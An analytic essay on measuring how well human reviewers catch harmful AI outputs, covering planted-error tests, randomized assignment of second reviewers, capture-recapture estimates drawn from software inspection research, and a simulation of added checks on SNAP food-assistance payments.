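If 40 of 200 planted harmful outputs get past people working alone and 24 of 200 get past pairs, the best estimate is that the second reviewer stops another 8% of harmful outputs. With a sample this small, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 15%. Repeating the test with three and four reviewers would show how the share of missed outputs changes as reviewers are added, which Sagan and Bunn could only assume.

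The test should record what people do about an error as well as whether they notice it. *EduPanel* (2026) describes an AI system that rates teaching videos. Experts who checked its ratings disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct outputs. But they changed only 21% of their own ratings where the AI was wrong, hardly more than the 17% they changed where it was right. Problems can also go unfixed after being flagged in systems of AI agents. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had an AI annotate 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. Something had flagged a problem in 31% of the runs, but the response didn't remove the problem in any of them.

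Planted errors also have to go in at the start of the process. According to Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, Anthropic's AI monitors flag about 100,000 records of AI agents' activity each week, and people read about 50 of them. If the company planted errors only among those 50, it would learn how well people judge the records they read, but not how many errors never reach them. A second person reading the same 50 records wouldn't catch those errors either.

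### Realism and patterns

The biggest weakness of planted errors is that they may not resemble real ones. Software engineers have planted errors since the 1970s, and critics soon objected that these were much easier to find than natural ones (recounted in Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001, *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content*). Easy planted errors would make every reviewer look better than they are. They could also make a second reviewer look unnecessary, because the first would catch nearly all of them.

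In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI reviewers. The best caught 71, the worst caught 30, and together they caught 93. The seven they all missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. A hospital that plants only wrong doses would therefore learn little about how often its reviewers overlook a missing warning. Litvak did not measure false alarms and does not know how closely the planted errors match those in real papers.

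Testing reviewers on real past mistakes helps. In the NASA experiments that produced Briand and colleagues' data, the researchers put back defects that people had made while writing the documents. But a collection of past mistakes includes only those that somebody eventually found, so it probably still leaves out the ones that are hardest to find.

Reviewers may also learn to expect errors. If plants raise the share of harmful outputs from 2% to 10%, people may look harder than they normally would. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) shows this effect in an AI reviewer checking figures from company accounts. The instructions counted each line checked as 3 minutes and each missed error as 10 hours. Checking all nine lines would take 27 minutes, which is worthwhile if more than 4.5% of drafts contain an error. The AI checked more when it was told the error rate was higher, though not exactly as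 the paper's theory predicted. To limit this effect in people, an organization could keep plants to about 1% of the queue and replace them often, but it would then need 20,000 outputs to test 200 plants.

In the same paper, the AI caught more planted errors as it checked more lines, from 32% with one check to 48% with three and 100% with nine. An organization could run the same test on its human reviewers. It might find that one reviewer given twice as long catches more errors than two reviewers.

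### Assigning reviewers at random

Ordinary records, even detailed ones, can mislead about whether a second reviewer helps. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that AI companies track defects in AI-generated work, including how serious each defect was, how long it took to surface, and whether and how people had reviewed the work. These records would show where review is failing. But if a company sends its riskiest outputs to two reviewers, those outputs may have more defects than the rest even if the second reviewer helped.

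Random assignment avoids this. Suppose a hospital has 20 teams that review similar messages. It picks ten at random to get a second reviewer and leaves the other ten with one reviewer. Every team receives the same number of messages and the same kinds of planted errors. The first reviewers have to know whether a colleague will check after them, since otherwise the test can't detect shirking. Assigning whole teams for several months is also better than assigning messages one by one, because someone who has a backup for only half their messages may keep the habits of working alone.

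With ten teams in each group, one careless team can distort the result. Measuring every team before the change and comparing how much each one improves would reduce that problem.

In the first phase, the hospital fixes the number of messages the teams send. Suppose teams with one reviewer let through 40 harmful messages per 10,000 and teams with two let through 24. In the second phase, the teams choose how many messages to send and what the AI may write about. The table shows one possible result.

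| | One reviewer | Two reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs | 12,000 | 15,000 |
| Share harmful before review | 2% | 2.4% |
| Share of harmful outputs that pass | 20% | 12% |
| Harmful outputs that pass | 48 | 43 |

The second reviewer still helps, but the gain has shrunk from 16 to about 5, partly because the teams with two reviewers expanded more and took on riskier uses. Harm on those teams rose from 24 to 43, but the comparison group shows that it would have reached 48 without the second reviewer. A hospital that looked only at the teams with two reviewers would see harm above the 40 it started with, and might wrongly conclude that the second reviewer had made things worse.

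*Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors* (El-Emam and Laitenberger, 1999) reports a controlled experiment by Porter and colleagues in which one, two or four people inspected computer code. Two inspectors were significantly more effective than one, but four were little better than two. This gives some support for adding a second reviewer but little for adding two more, though people who inspect code for defects may behave differently from those who approve a stream of mostly sound AI outputs.

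### Why counting incidents is not enough

For rare harms, it takes far too long to use the simpler method of adding a reviewer and seeing whether serious incidents become less common. Suppose a serious harm gets through once in every 10,000 outputs with one reviewer, and a second reviewer would halve that rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance, the organization would need about 470,000 outputs in each group. It would expect about 47 incidents in the group with one reviewer and 24 in the group with two. At 10,000 outputs a month in each group, the test would take almost four years. If only one incident in ten comes to light, it would take nearly 40 years.

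A month without incidents is very weak evidence that a second reviewer helps. The chance of no incidents in 10,000 outputs is 37% with one reviewer and 61% with two. Managers who add a reviewer after a bad month will often see an improvement that is mostly due to luck.

Planting errors allows a much smaller test, because every planted error gives reviewers a chance to fail. If one reviewer misses 20% of planted errors and two miss 10%, about 200 planted errors in each group are enough for the same 80% chance of detecting the difference. The organization then has to assume that its reviewers miss the rare harm about as often as they miss planted errors. That is a large assumption, but the organization can examine it. Incidents are still worth investigating individually, since each may reveal a kind of error that nobody thought to plant.

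### Estimating what both reviewers missed

An organization can also estimate, without planting any errors, how many remain. Biologists developed the method, called *capture-recapture*, to count animals. They catch some, mark them and let them go, then catch a second batch. If most of the second batch is marked, the population must be small.

For reviewers, the errors are the animals. Suppose two people separately read the same outputs. One finds 40 errors, the other finds 30, and 24 of these are the same. The second person has found 24 of the first person's 40, or 60%. If they also found 60% of all the errors, their 30 must come from a total of 50. In general, the estimate is the two counts multiplied together and divided by the overlap:

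40 × 30 / 24 = 50.

| | Second reviewer found | Second reviewer missed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reviewer found | 24 | 16 | 40 |
| First reviewer missed | 6 | 4 (estimated) | 10 |
| Total | 30 | 20 | 50 |

The two reviewers found 46 different errors between them, so an estimated 4 remain. Someone has to confirm that the 46 are real, since reviewers also flag sound outputs. The method also requires both reviewers to read everything, because if the second sees only what the first approved, there can be no overlap and the calculation fails. *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) shows that an organization that kept each reviewer's totals but not the overlap can still make an estimate if it has data from several items. Recording the overlap should make the estimate more precise.

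The method assumes independent errors. When some errors are hard for everyone, the reviewers' findings overlap more than they would if errors were independent, and the estimate is too low. In the earlier example with 160 easy harmful outputs and 40 hard ones, each reviewer finds 160 and they have 146 in common. The formula gives a total of about 175 instead of 200. The reviewers have already found 174, so the organization would conclude that about one remains when the true number is 26. An estimate of the total that is only 12% too low can therefore be almost useless for estimating how many errors remain, and it can falsely reassure the organization when its reviewers miss the same errors. When reviewers have different specialties, the estimate is too high. For the doctor and lawyer in the earlier example, it is about 11 remaining errors when there are between 3 and 4.

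### How capture-recapture fared in software inspection

Researchers at Bell Labs first applied capture-recapture to software inspections, but they didn't know the true number of defects, so they could only ask the inspectors whether the estimates seemed plausible. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam found in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections* that the method underestimated the number of remaining faults, and they proposed a correction based on experience.

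Briand and colleagues tested the method more thoroughly, using eight documents with 15 to 29 known defects each. Six to eight software professionals at NASA had read the documents separately, and the researchers combined their results into imaginary teams of two to six. The estimates of the number of defects were generally too low. With fewer than four inspectors, no formula met the researchers' standard, which required a typical error of at most 20% and no wildly wrong estimates. With three inspectors, one of the steadier formulas was typically 27% too low, and another once gave 15 times the true number. For larger teams, estimates were better with formulas that allow for some defects being harder to find than others.

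Even a 20% error in the estimated total number of defects can produce a much larger error in the number thought to remain. El-Emam and Laitenberger cite a review that found that inspections catch 57% of defects on average. If a document has 100 defects and inspectors find 57, an estimate 20% too low puts the total at 80. This implies that 23 defects remain, when the true number is 43.

A poor estimate of the number of defects can still support a good decision. El-Emam and Laitenberger simulated two-person inspections and tested whether the estimate led to the right decision about reinspecting a document. The best formula did better than the common practice of never reinspecting. In *Evaluation of capture-recapture models for estimating the abundance of naturally-occurring defects*, Walia and Carver (2008) found that estimates for natural defects in student projects were too low after one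 inspection and too high after two. In *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*, Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues concluded that researchers had evaluated the method extensively but still needed experience of using it.

For AI review, the method works best as a warning, because a large estimate of remaining errors is a good reason to look again, but a small one is weak evidence that few remain. An organization could occasionally have four people read the same 1,000 outputs, which would cost $8,000 at the $2 per check used earlier. If 2% of outputs were harmful, the sample would contain about 20 harmful outputs, which is within the range that Briand and colleagues studied.

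### Measuring the cost and success of human checks

Planners often have to guess how well reviewers check. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) simulated an added human check on payments from SNAP, the main food assistance program in the United States. From October 2027, states whose payment errors reach 6% of benefits will have to pay part of the benefits. One response is to have an experienced colleague check a caseworker's decision before the state pays benefits.

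The simulation used real payment errors from 2024 to compare three ways of directing these checks: using a statistical risk model to pick cases, using an AI to flag specific discrepancies, or combining the two. Of 27 jurisdictions at or above 6%, the risk model brought 25 below it, AI flags 19, and the combination 26. Where the risk model alone and the combination could both reach the target, the risk model typically cost about seven times as much.

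The size of that advantage depends heavily on assumptions about people's speed and accuracy. Chohlas-Wood assumed that an ordinary check of one part of a case takes 10 minutes and succeeds half the time, while checking an AI flag takes 5 minutes and corrects 80% of the real errors. Chohlas-Wood then varied these figures.

| Assumption | Cost of risk model alone, relative to the combination |
|---|---|
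| Main assumptions | 7 times |
| Ordinary checks succeed 80% of the time | 2.8 times |
| Ordinary checks take 5 minutes | 3.5 times |
| Ordinary checks take 20 minutes | 14 times |
| Checking a flag takes 10 minutes | 4.2 times |

The combination stays cheaper throughout, which is a strength of the study. But the simulation allows 20 minutes to check earned and unearned income, while experienced caseworkers in a case study that Chohlas-Wood cites checked both in under 5 minutes. At that speed, the risk model alone would cost less than twice as much as the combination if the cost ratio kept falling in proportion, though flags might also take less than 5 minutes to check. We would learn more from timing a few hundred real checks than from further simulation.

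Chatrath and colleagues measure more of the process directly. They use one set of cases to find the cheapest review policy that meets a reliability target, then test that policy on cases they have set aside. The separate test guards against the common mistake of judging a policy on the same cases used to choose it. If an organization tries six approval rules on the same 200 plants and keeps the best, that rule probably did well partly by luck, so the organization needs fresh plants to learn how good the rule is. Whoever runs the evaluation still has to supply a model of how the human reviewers perform. The evaluation measures the share of cases that go to a person, but that share is little guide to reliability if the model is wrong about the person's accuracy.

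The SNAP simulation also assumes that caseworkers make the same mistakes they made in 2024, so it can't show whether they would become less careful once a colleague was checking. States are unusually well placed to find out, because their auditors already investigate a random sample of cases each month, re-interviewing recipients and gathering new information. A state could introduce the extra check in randomly chosen offices and have the auditors examine the caseworkers' original decisions as well as the final payments. If the original decisions got worse only in the offices with the extra check, the state could subtract the added mistakes from the number the reviewers caught.
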